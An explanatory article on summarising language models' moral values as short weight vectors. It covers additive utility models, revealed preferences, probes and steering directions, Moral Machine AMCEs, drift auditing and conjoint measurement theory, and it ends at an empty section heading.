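# Low-dimensional moral weight vectors as summaries of what AI models value

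## What is a moral weight vector, and what would make it a faithful summary?

A moral weight vector is a short list of numbers, one for each named moral dimension, such as care, fairness or respect for authority. Each number is meant to measure how much that dimension counts in the choices of a model, usually a large language model. The idea comes from decision theory, where similar weights describe how people choose between homes or jobs that differ in several respects.

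Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, gives an example of care in conflict with authority: a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Suppose an auditor, someone whose job is to check how a model behaves, asks a model whether the nurse should give the drug now or wait for approval. The auditor first scores both options from 0 to 1 on three dimensions. Giving the drug gets 0.9 for care, 0.4 for fairness (other patients have to wait for their approvals) and 0.1 for authority. Waiting gets 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the model's weights are 0.5 for care, 0.2 for fairness and 0.3 for authority, the totals are:

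Give the drug: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.56

Wait: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.44

So the forecast is that the model will favour giving the drug. Swap the weights on care and authority and the totals become 0.40 and 0.60, and the forecast flips. The general formula is

V(x) = w1·u1(x) + w2·u2(x) + ... + wn·un(x)

Here x is an option and n is the number of dimensions. u1(x) is the level of option x on the first dimension, w1 is the weight on that dimension, and V(x) is the total. The features the u's measure are called attributes, and a model of choice with this form is called an additive model. Decision theorists have worked out the conditions under which a set of preferences can be represented in this form.

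The weights depend on the scales used to score each value. An auditor who scored care from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 would need a care weight one tenth as large to predict the same choices, so a care weight of 0.5 means little without a definition of one point of care.

Language models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so researchers often use the logistic formula to turn the gap between two totals into a probability: P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(a) − V(b))). The gap of 0.12 above gives the drug a probability of about 0.53. If every weight were twenty times larger, the gap would be 2.4 and the probability about 0.92. Larger weights in the same ratios leave the same option ahead but make the model more likely to pick it.

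### Values as dispositions to choose

"Learned model values" here means dispositions, produced by training, to choose some things over others, whether or not the model can report them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) likewise treat preferences as "dispositions to choose one thing over another". This lets them set aside whether a model is conscious or feels pleasure. They made each of twenty models carry out the tasks it picked, so that its choices had consequences. Economists call preferences measured this way "revealed" rather than "stated".

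Training can produce a disposition that nobody intended. Training often rewards models for doing tedious work, yet the models in this experiment chose the shorter version of a job more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative.

The clause about reporting matters because a model's choices and its reports about them don't always match. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. One agent was always shopping for a condo, another for a refrigerator. Each agent had randomly drawn weights for five attributes and always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights.

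The researchers then gave the models new pairs of options and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind their choices, working backward from the probability formula above. These estimates tracked the original weights closely, with correlations of .84 and .87. The models' own descriptions of how heavily they weighed each attribute matched the estimated weights only in part (.54 and .50), so an auditor who relied on those descriptions would have got a less accurate picture.

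A model's disposition to choose also depends on how the question is put. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), models' abstract statements of value agree much better with their forced choices in concrete scenarios if the models may answer "neutral" to the abstract questions. When the concrete scenarios also allow a neutral answer, many models choose it nearly every time, which lowers the correlation between statements and choices to about zero or below.

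### Where the named dimensions come from

Most lists of dimensions come from one of two theories in psychology. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other social and cultural psychologists developed Moral Foundations Theory (MFT) from 2004 on. It sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity (also called purity) and, in some versions, liberty, and traces each to an evolved psychological system. In 2023 the theory's developers split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to merit). MFT describes what people moralize, not whether they should. Psychologists dispute whether its foundations are the right way to divide up morality.

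The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Refined versions have about twenty. The values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Power, for instance, lies across from universalism. Several, such as hedonism, are not moral values in the ordinary sense, so a Schwartz profile covers more than morality.

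According to Schwartz's (2022) summary, people rank the values by importance, and trade-offs among competing values guide their actions, but a value influences action only where it is relevant. A weighted sum can meet that last condition. For example, if two options score the same on tradition, the weight on tradition doesn't affect which option has the higher total.

### Weights and directions

Researchers use "value vector" to mean either the list of weights described so far, which they infer from choices, or a direction inside the model.

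A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers called an activation. In one of the small open models that Reblitz-Richardson studied, the list has 2,048 entries. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from that list. It multiplies each entry by a coefficient, adds up the results, and counts the concept as present if the total is high enough. (Programmers also call these coefficients weights, which can be confusing.) Together, the coefficients define a direction, a vector in the space of activations along which the concept appears to vary.

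Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of six moral foundations, using 32 moral sentences per foundation, each matched with a neutral sentence. This produced six directions of 2,048 numbers each, whereas a weight vector for the same foundations would have six numbers in total. The care direction helps detect that a text is about care, but it doesn't measure how much care counts against authority when the nurse has to decide.

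Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, to see how its output changes. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions for probing and steering, using truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In each case, the direction that best detected the concept was different from the one that best changed it.

A direction that steers well may also fail to capture the value it is named after. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built steering directions for twenty Schwartz values using several methods. Some methods produced directions whose arrangement partly matched Schwartz's circle, while others steered about as well but produced directions with almost no trace of it.

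An experiment in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) connects the two senses of the term. The researchers had two open models choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a single utility score to each task, and trained a probe to predict those scores from activations. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, they then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from the activations for the other's. Varying the sign and strength of this change moved the model's probability of choosing a given task from about 0.01 to about 0.99.

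That is strong evidence that something inside the model controls choice. In the formula, though, it looks like V(x), an overall score for how favourable an option is. The evidence doesn't show that the model has separate w's, since it could compute an overall score without ever giving care and authority their own weights.

### Three grades of faithfulness

A weight vector can be faithful to a model in three senses. It has predictive faithfulness if it forecasts choices the model has not yet made. It has structural faithfulness if the model's choices meet the conditions under which a weighted sum can represent them. It has mechanistic faithfulness, the most demanding of the three, if something inside the model corresponds to the weights and produces the model's choices.

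A hospital might use an AI model that follows just orders and refuses unjust ones. Suppose an auditor tests it on cases in which 95 out of 100 orders are just, scores each option on care, fairness and authority, and fits a positive weight on authority. If obeying and refusing always score the same on care and fairness, only the authority score affects the vector's prediction. On new cases from the same hospital, the vector will correctly predict the model's choice about 95 times in 100, which most people would call a good forecast.

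Yet no weights could reproduce all of the model's choices. Obeying scores higher on authority than refusing whether the order is just or unjust, so a positive weight gets every unjust order wrong and a negative weight gets every just one wrong. The model has a rule to obey orders, with an exception for unjust ones, and nothing in it corresponds to the authority weight. The vector therefore has predictive faithfulness but not the other two kinds, and all its errors are on unjust orders, which an auditor would presumably care about most.

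A weight vector can also be structurally faithful when the model's mechanism doesn't match it. Suppose each option either satisfies or violates care, fairness and authority, and a different model chooses by running through a checklist. It picks the option that satisfies care, looks at fairness if the options tie on care, and looks at authority if they tie again. This model never multiplies or adds anything, but weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce every choice it can make, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1.

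In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) make the same point about rankings in general: choices that fit a ranking may still come from a process with no moral content. This applies even to the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained on weighted sums. The regression recovered weights that describe the models' decisions, but it doesn't show how the networks make those decisions.

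### Four ways to fail

A weight vector can fail because an attribute is missing from the list, a weight changes with context, attributes combine in some way other than a sum, or there is no stable ordering to summarize.

A missing attribute is hard to notice because the weights of the listed attributes include its influence. Suppose the auditor lists care but not consent, and every patient in the cases has asked for the painkiller. Consent and care then always favour the same choice, so the fitted care weight includes the effect of both. The forecasts stay accurate until a patient refuses the drug. The missing attribute need not be moral. Wang and colleagues found that several models strongly favoured an option because of its position in the prompt, so they added a separate term for position to the fitted formula to keep its effect out of the other scores.

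*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models' priorities change with context. It compares two ten-number Schwartz profiles for each of ten models, one from an abstract questionnaire and one from concrete conflicts between values. Benevolence and tradition had higher relative priority in the conflicts than in the questionnaire for all ten models, while conformity and power had lower relative priority for nine. Some of this may reflect the change of instrument, since endorsing a value in a questionnaire is different from favoring it in a conflict. But an auditor who took weights from the questionnaire would have misjudged how the models resolved the conflicts.

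A model whose choices depend on context can still be additive, because context can change how an option scores without changing the weights. In the earlier example, the weights (0.3 for care, 0.2 for fairness, 0.5 for authority) favoured waiting. If the nurse instead works at a hospital whose rules allow the painkiller for dying patients, giving the drug scores 0.9 on authority instead of 0.1. With the same weights, its total rises from 0.40 to 0.80, and it beats waiting at 0.60.

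*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) distinguishes two ways a choice can depend on context. In the first, the properties the chooser cares about change with the context, as in framing effects. In the second, the chooser always cares about the same properties, but some of them concern the context, such as whether an option conforms to a local norm. A fixed weight vector can represent the second kind of chooser but not the first, because the properties that concern the context can be included as attributes.

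Attributes interact, rather than simply adding up, when the effect of one depends on the level of another. Some patterns look like interactions but still fit the formula. For example, a model can give more importance to the first death than to the hundredth, because u can curve. But the formula cannot represent a reversal like the one in the hospital model, where obedience counts for an option when the order is just and against it when the order is unjust.

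An additive formula can handle even this case if we add an attribute, "carries out an unjust order", with a weight of −2 against a weight of 1 on authority. Obeying a just order then scores 1, obeying an unjust one scores −1, and refusing either scores 0, so the sum gets every case right. But the list of attributes is now longer, and an auditor who adds one for every exception will end up with a formula that fits everything seen so far and summarizes nothing. The claim that a model is additive is therefore meaningful only if the list of attributes is fixed beforehand.

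This kind of repair doesn't work when the choices have no stable order. Wasson and colleagues illustrate this with three military targets. Hitting the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, hitting the second would damage an ally's tanks, and the third is a religious site. If a model judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, no three numbers can match its judgments. The team tested five models on sets of dilemmas built from moral foundations. For 36 of 60 sets, a single ordering agreed with at least half the choices on every pair. For only 8 sets did an ordering agree with at least nine in ten choices on every pair. The models answered without reasoning first, so the results concern their snap judgments.

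Cycles can also arise when a model's answers come from several orderings, each of them coherent. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from the order A, B, C, a third from B, C, A and a third from C, A, B. It will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that such mixtures often predicted models' choices better than any single ordering did, though they made no claim about the mechanism. The number of orderings varied widely. On dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one was enough to predict the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B, while predicting those of DeepSeek-R1 14B took nearly five.

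## What would an auditor gain from a short list of weights?

An auditor can read a weight vector and easily compare it with another model's. The vector leaves a lot out, but the alternative is a record of thousands of answers, which is too long to read through and hard to compare between models.

An auditor can also estimate a short list of weights from relatively few of the model's choices. If options can differ on twelve moral attributes, each either present or absent, there are 4,096 possible options and more than 8 million pairs, far too many to test. But if the model is additive, its choices depend on only twelve weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives a rule of thumb that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per variable to predict new cases better than equal weights do. For twelve attributes, that means 180 to 240 observations.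 Dawes was considering numerical outcomes such as grades, and a choice between two options carries less information than a grade, so an auditor would need more observations, but probably thousands at most. This saving depends on the model being at least roughly additive, because the auditor never tests most of the 8 million pairs.

### Noticing drift

A vector can also reveal that a model has changed. Companies sometimes update a model without renaming it, and customers fine-tune models (train them further on a narrow set of examples), which can alter behaviour unrelated to the examples. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Training on the harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to carry out harmful requests. A single overall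 score would have missed this, because only some of the dimensions Kaplan measured changed. Those dimensions were tendencies to misbehave, not moral weights, but a list of weights should have the same advantage over one "ethics score".

An auditor who compares two vectors needs to know how far apart they would be if nothing had changed. Kaplan's solution is a null test, which samples the same model twice and checks that the difference is about zero. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that 97.5 to 98.8% of answers matched when Claude models were given identical prompts two to four weeks apart. But in another part of the study, one component of a model's moral judgments halved over seven weeks, while a related component stayed the same to three decimals, even though the recorded model identifier had not changed.

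Openly announced releases differ too. *The Moving Target* (2026) tracked four families of open models on 200 fixed questions and found that scores changed by an average of about 6 to 9 percentage points from one release to the next. It advises developers to report the version and date with every score and to audit again after each major release.

A list of weights can help an auditor tell whether a model's priorities have changed or only weakened. The ratios between weights change in the first case, whereas in the second every weight shrinks by the same factor. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) makes a similar distinction when comparing languages. Models' rankings of moral priorities stayed much the same across language conditions (the average rank correlation was 0.88), but the models judged more leniently in Chinese. An auditor who looked only at how often a model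 condemned something could have mistaken that leniency for a different set of values.

### Letting outsiders object

People who can't inspect a neural network can still object to a weight on a short list. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in which the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and the American Civil Liberties Union and others objected. Each side brought in ballistics experts to defend its preferred bullet. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, first asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers named three aims: stopping the person shot from firing back, avoiding serious injury, and avoiding harm to bystanders. The researchers then asked the ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those aims. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet that scored highest stopped people more effectively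 than the old one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

An audit could divide the work in a similar way. Technical staff would estimate a model's weight on authority, and a patients' group or a regulator could say that it is too high without knowing anything about activations.

However, the Denver case makes the weights look a little more useful than they were. Dawes mentions in a footnote that only eight bullets were worth considering, because for each of the rest, another bullet was at least as good on both effectiveness and harm. Any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight, so much of the benefit came from agreeing on the dimensions. The policymakers were also free to choose their weights, whereas an auditor has to discover weights that a model may not have.

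### Weighted sums as models of judges

Psychologists have long tried to summarise people's judgments with short lists of weights. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, proposed using weighted sums to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind". In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called such a sum a "paramorphic representation" of a judge, meaning that it simulates the judge's verdicts although the judge doesn't compute a weighted sum.

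These sums often predicted better than the judges they were modeled on. In one study that Dawes reviews, 80 psychology students predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, such as test scores. Their predictions had an average correlation of .33 with the real grades. Researchers then fitted a weighted sum to each judge's predictions, and the sums correlated .50. One explanation was that the sum captures the judge's policy without the inconsistency. That would help an auditor, because language models are inconsistent too.

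Dawes and Corrigan tested this explanation with improper linear models, whose weights come from a source such as intuition or chance instead of being chosen to best fit the outcome. They drew weights at random, fixing only the signs so that each measure counted in the right direction. The random weights averaged .51, about the same as the weights fitted to the judges, and equal weights did better than either, at .60. So the success of the fitted weights was no evidence that they had captured anything particular to the judges beyond which measures mattered and in which direction.

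A weighted sum can approximate even a rule that has no separate additive effects. In another experiment Dawes reports, the researchers assigned values to ellipses using the formula ij + jk + ik, where i is size, j is eccentricity and k is greyness. Every term in the formula is an interaction, but a sum of the three features with equal weights still correlated .97 with the true values.

This works because raising i, j or k raises the value whatever the other two are, a relationship Dawes calls conditionally monotone. The sum mostly goes wrong when the scores are lopsided. An ellipse with scores of 1, 1 and 5 has a higher sum than one with 2, 2 and 2 (7 against 6), but the formula gives it a lower value (11 against 12). Moral dilemmas tend to be lopsided, since they set an option that does very well on one moral value against an option that does well on another. This defence of weighted sums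 also doesn't apply where an attribute's effect reverses, as in the hospital model that obeys just orders and refuses unjust ones, because the relationship is then not monotone.

### The flat maximum

If random weights can predict as well as fitted ones, an auditor can't tell from a good forecast which weights are the model's own. Decision researchers call this the flat maximum, because a graph of accuracy against the choice of weights has a plateau at the top, where many different vectors are about equally accurate.

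Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explains why. If a single predictor and the outcome are both scaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one, using the wrong weight loses a share of the outcome's variance equal to the square of the error. If the right weight is 0.9 and the forecaster uses 0.8, the loss is 0.1 squared, or 1%. Wainer concludes that unequal weights are rarely worth the trouble if prediction is the only goal. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) likewise argues that the plateau is useful because it lets people pick whichever model is cheapest and easiest to use. But an auditor who reports that a model puts 0.5 on care and 0.3 on authority is making a claim about the weights themselves.

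How flat the plateau is depends on the test cases. Dawes compares two sums, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, and notes that they correlate .80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y have equal variance and a correlation of r, the correlation between the sums is (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r). Now let X be how far one option beats another on care, and Y how far it beats it on authority. One weight vector counts authority double and the other counts care double. If X and Y follow a normal distribution centred on zero, it is possible to work out how often the two vectors favour the same option:

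| Correlation between the care and authority gaps | Correlation between the two totals | How often the vectors agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 88% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 67% |
| −0.8 | 0 | 50% |

Two weight vectors that rank care and authority in opposite orders predict nearly the same choices when those values usually favour the same option. When the values usually conflict, as in the case of the nurse and the painkiller, the predictions agree no more often than chance. An auditor who wants to learn the weights should therefore test the model on conflicts. Ordinary use may contain few of them, so a vector can predict a model's everyday behaviour well and still rank the two values in the wrong order.

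### The Moral Machine and the AMCE

The best-known moral weight vectors come from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which used an online game in which a self-driving car is about to crash and the player chooses who dies. The scenarios varied nine factors: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, high or low status, lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers, pedestrians or passengers, and staying on course or swerving. Players from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

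The team reduced these decisions to nine numbers by computing an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each factor. The AMCE is the change in the probability of a choice when one factor changes, averaged over all settings of the others. For age it was 0.49, meaning that the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones. In a straight choice between the two, the probabilities would be roughly 75% and 25%. The AMCE ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the factor has no systematic effect.

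All nine AMCEs are in units of probability, so they are easier to compare than weights that depend on how an auditor scores care. They still depend on the size of the change in each factor, since saving four extra people has a larger effect than saving one. They also depend on the mix of scenarios. Because an average can hide interactions too, an AMCE is not quite the w of an additive model.

A vector of nine numbers carried a good deal of information about a country. When Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by the distance between their vectors, they got three clusters that broadly matched geography and culture. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America. Countries whose vectors differed more from that of the United States also tended to differ more from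 it in culture, as measured by a separate survey of values (the correlation was 0.49).

The vector also gave outsiders something specific to dispute. A German ethics commission had ruled in 2017 that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by age, which conflicts with the 0.49. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the measurement. They argue that the public appeared to want lives treated unequally because of the game's trolley-type format, and report that studies with a revised format challenge that finding. Their objection matters to anyone who uses the human vector as a standard for machines.

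### Models as nine numbers

Several researchers have given language models Moral Machine scenarios, computed the nine AMCEs and measured the Euclidean distance between each model's vector and the human one. This distance is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons, covering 75 model configurations that each judged 5,000 or 10,000 scenarios. The distance from the human vector fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size, and size accounted for half of the variation in distance (on a logarithmic scale). Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the human vector, especially the small ones. Takemoto detected no effect of a later release date after controlling for size.

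Comparing models by their distance from the human vector is practical only with a compact summary. But the distance reduces nine numbers to one and loses the direction of the difference. If one model's AMCE for age is 0.3 too high and another's AMCE for species is 0.3 too low, and both match people on everything else, they are equally far from the human vector. A model may also get closer simply by adopting the public's preference for people of high status.

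The vector can also change with the prompt. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as particular kinds of people, such as someone with a PhD or someone very religious. With no persona, GPT-4o's vector was a distance of 0.85 from the human one. Its vectors as a conservative and as a progressive were 0.48 apart, although human players' politics made little difference to their choices. The progressive persona also reversed GPT-4o's preference for sparing people of higher status. A vector should therefore be published with the prompt as well as the model version and date.

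Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, used Moral Machine scores to audit four models. They asked the models which person or group a robot should help first in a home, a classroom or a public service such as a hotel. The questions covered three of the nine factors (number, age and status) in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and produced 57,600 decisions. They compared these decisions with each country's AMCEs, rescaled so that the country with the weakest preference scored 0 and the one with the strongest scored 1. On saving more people, the United States scored 0.68 and Japan scored 0. A score of 0 means that Japan's preference was the weakest of 117 countries, not that it had none.

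The models mostly failed to follow these differences. In many cases, they helped the larger group every time, whatever the country. Calibration was nearly twice as strong in the Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese. Ng and Kasneci argue that nobody can see how a model treats different cultures without some set of coordinates, and that others can revise this one. They don't think a robot in Japan should copy the Japanese score.

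### How much does one vector capture?

A vector is of little use to an auditor if it changes with each measurement. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, found mostly stable profiles. They had six models rate the wrongness of 90 short stories, each of which violates one moral foundation, and repeated the exercise five times. The models scored from 0.51 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 0.77 (GPT-4) on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. All six judged violations of care and fairness more harshly than violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity.

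In several models, ratings of loyalty and authority were less repeatable than the ratings overall, and Gemini's agreement on loyalty was only 0.05. The researchers also kept the prompt fixed and the models' randomness at its minimum, which is about the easiest test of stability.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the context much more. They put 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to 106 models in 625 situations, and converted the answers into scores on the ten Schwartz values. They did the same with the answers of about 95,000 people. Each model and each country became a cloud of points in a ten-dimensional space, with a centre and a spread.

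The squared distance between two such clouds comes partly from the gap between their centres and partly from differences in spread. Between models and human groups, the gap between centres made up about 92% of the total, so a list of ten averages captures nearly all of the difference this method can detect between models and people. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

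Yet Zhang and colleagues call static vectors "fundamentally inadequate" for describing a model's values. The two findings are compatible, because the 92% describes how models differ from people and doesn't measure how much a model's own answers change between situations. Pressure from social norms in the prompt significantly shifted eight of the ten values, and pressure from social hierarchy shifted six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most easily, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. A single average would give an auditor a fair idea of a model's benevolence score in most of these situations, but a much poorer idea of its power score.

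## When can preferences be written as a weighted sum?

Some patterns of choice can't be reproduced by any weighted sum. Around 1960, economists and psychologists began to work out which ones can, in a theory called conjoint measurement. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* introduces the theory to people who help others make decisions involving several criteria (MCDM stands for multiple criteria decision making).

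The theory requires only a record of choices, so it applies to a language model as well as to someone choosing a flat, and an auditor can use it without access to the model's activations. It assumes that the chooser can compare any two options and has transitive preferences. Language models often don't meet both conditions, but we assume for now that the model does.

### Preferential independence

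Suppose two treatments score the same on authority but differ on care and fairness. If an AI model has additive preferences and prefers one treatment when both follow protocol, it must also prefer that treatment when both break protocol. Decision theorists call this preferential independence. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the ranking of options that differ only within the group doesn't depend on the levels they share on the other attributes. Preferences as a whole are independent if this holds for every group.

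In any weighted sum, a score that two options share adds the same amount to both totals, so changing that shared score can't change which option is preferred. If it clearly does change even one preference, no additive formula for that list of attributes can represent the preferences.

The hospital model that obeys just orders and refuses unjust ones violates independence in this way, and a similar case with loyalty shows why in two lines. Suppose that loyalty makes an act better in a model's eyes when the cause is fair, and worse when the cause is unjust. Let w be the weight on loyalty, and compare a loyal act (scored 1) with a disloyal one (scored 0) that matches it in every other way:

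Fair cause: w × 1 + rest > w × 0 + rest, so w > 0

Unjust cause: w × 1 + rest < w × 0 + rest, so w < 0

The weight on loyalty can't be both positive and negative. Using a curved scale for loyalty doesn't help, because the gap between "loyal" and "disloyal" would also have to be both positive and negative.

Other violations are harder to spot. A model might give more weight to pain relief when a doctor has authorised it, and score options as care × authority + fairness, with each attribute running from 1 to 3. Option P has 2 for care and 1 for fairness, and option Q has 1 for care and 2.5 for fairness. If both have 1 for authority, Q wins by 3.5 to 3. If both have 3 for authority, P wins by 7 to 5.5. Authority changes the rate at which the model trades care for fairness. But the model always prefers more of each attribute, so an auditor who varied one attribute at a time and recorded which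 option won would miss the violation.

### How independence leads to a sum

A sum clearly requires independence. Much less obviously, independence is also enough to guarantee a sum if there are at least three attributes and some technical conditions hold. The proof constructs a kind of ruler.

Bouyssou and Pirlot explain the idea with a consultant who is choosing an office. The consultant would accept a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20 if the share of clients living near the office rose from 70% to 78%. Starting from 78%, the share would have to rise to 88% to make up for the same five minutes. The two increases are therefore worth the same to the consultant, and five minutes of commuting can serve as the unit for measuring client access without the consultant having to say how important anything is. Further steps extend the scale, and a smaller unit makes it finer.

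An auditor could build a ruler for a language model in the same way. The unit might be one breach of protocol, and the auditor would look for the amount of extra pain relief at which the model accepts the breach half the time.

Two technical conditions let us measure value in equal steps. The first, restricted solvability, says that if an option beats a rival when its care score is high and loses when its care score is low, the two tie at some score in between. The second, the Archimedean condition, says that no difference is infinitely large compared with another, so enough equal steps will eventually cover any distance on the scale.

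With these in place, the theorem for three or more attributes is as follows. Suppose that every combination of levels is a possible option, that restricted solvability holds for every attribute, and that at least three attributes are essential, meaning that each makes a difference to some choice. Then the preferences fit the formula

V(x) = v1(x1) + v2(x2) + ... + vn(xn)

if and only if they are complete, transitive, independent and Archimedean. Here x1 is the level of option x on the first attribute, and v1 converts that level into value.

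In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959), the economist Gerard Debreu proved a version of this theorem that assumes continuity instead of solvability. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey used algebra to reach a similar result for two attributes. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) showed that the later algebraic results cover every case that Debreu's theorem covers, and some others.

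Wakker also warns against treating the technical conditions as harmless. Continuity has no observable consequences on its own, but combined with the other conditions it can rule out choices that somebody might actually make. The technical conditions matter for the checklist model, which compares options on care first, then fairness, then authority. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce its choices only because each option either satisfies or violates each value. If care could instead take any level from 0 to 1, any advantage in care, however small, would have to outweigh the largest possible advantage in fairness. No weight on care would be large enough, because there is always a smaller advantage in care. The model's preferences would still be complete, transitive and independent, but they would fail solvability, because two options never tie unless they are identical.

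The requirement that every combination be possible is hard to meet with moral attributes. An option can't break a promise if nobody made one, and a test can't include a lethal act that harms no one. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that theorems for incomplete sets of combinations are hard to obtain.

### The extra condition for two attributes

Independence is not enough if only two attributes matter. With just care and authority, it means only that more care is better at every level of authority, or worse at every level, and likewise for authority. With three attributes, independence is a much stronger requirement because it also covers pairs, as in the example of care traded for fairness.

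The missing condition is the Thomsen condition, named after the mathematician Gerhard Thomsen. Take three levels of care (c1, c2, c3) and three of authority (a1, a2, a3). The condition requires that if (c1, a2) ties with (c2, a1), and (c2, a3) ties with (c3, a2), then (c1, a3) ties with (c3, a1). In an additive model, this follows from adding the two equations and cancelling c2 and a2.

The condition also has a geometric meaning. On a graph with care on one axis and authority on the other, each curve connects options that the model likes equally. The preferences are additive if stretching the two axes can turn all these curves into parallel straight lines. Debreu based the proof on a theorem about when three families of curves can become three families of parallel lines.

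Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of nine options that satisfies independence but fits no sum. With care and authority as the attributes, it looks like this:

| Rank | Care | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | high |
| 2 | medium | high |
| 3 | high | medium |
| 4 | high | low |
| 5 | medium | medium |
| 6 | low | high |
| 7 | low | medium |
| 8 | medium | low |
| 9 | low | low |

More care is better at each level of authority, and more authority is better at each level of care. Now compare ranks 2 and 3, then ranks 7 and 8:

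care(medium) + authority(high) > care(high) + authority(medium)

care(low) + authority(medium) > care(medium) + authority(low)

Add the two lines, cancel the medium levels, and what remains is

care(low) + authority(high) > care(high) + authority(low)

So rank 6 should be above rank 4. A model with this ranking would look sensible in any simple check, but no weight vector could produce it.

### When attributes come in a few levels

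Moral dilemmas for language models often use attributes with only a few levels, such as no harm, injury and death. An auditor then can't search for the exact level at which two options tie, and the standard theorems don't apply. A third attribute may not help. *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on All Components* gives an example in which independence holds but the Thomsen condition fails because only two of the attributes are solvable.

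For a finite set of options, mathematicians know necessary and sufficient conditions for writing preferences as a weighted sum, but there are infinitely many of them, and no finite selection is enough for every case. An auditor with a particular set of choices doesn't need to check them one by one. Each choice gives an inequality between two sums, and linear programming, a standard technique, either finds values that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. If none exist, the auditor can look for the values that violate the fewest inequalities.

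When a solution exists, it usually isn't the only one. In another of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples, with six options, the middle level of one attribute can be worth either a third or two thirds of the top level, and both values reproduce the entire ranking. So even when a set of numbers fits a model's choices perfectly, quite different numbers may fit them equally well.

### Interactions that disappear

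Some interactions are compatible with an additive model. Suppose a model rates acts by multiplying care by fairness, where care is 1 or 2 and fairness is 1 or 3. Raising care adds 1 to the rating if fairness is 1 and 3 if fairness is 3, so care and fairness interact in the ratings. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and taking logarithms doesn't change which act has the higher rating. Raising care adds 0.69 to the natural logarithm of the rating at either level of fairness, so a sum fits the model's choices perfectly.

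An interaction in a model's ratings of wrongness, on a scale from 1 to 10 for example, doesn't by itself show that the model's choices aren't additive. To show that, the interaction has to remain however the scale is stretched, as long as the order of the ratings stays the same. The loyalty reversal and the ranking of nine options both meet this condition.

The auditor can no longer stretch the scale freely if the totals must also predict how often the model picks each option. The logistic formula calculates that probability from the gap between two totals, so replacing the totals with their logarithms changes the prediction. A weighted sum can therefore match which option a model favours even when no weighted sum matches how strongly the model favours it.

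### Choices under risk

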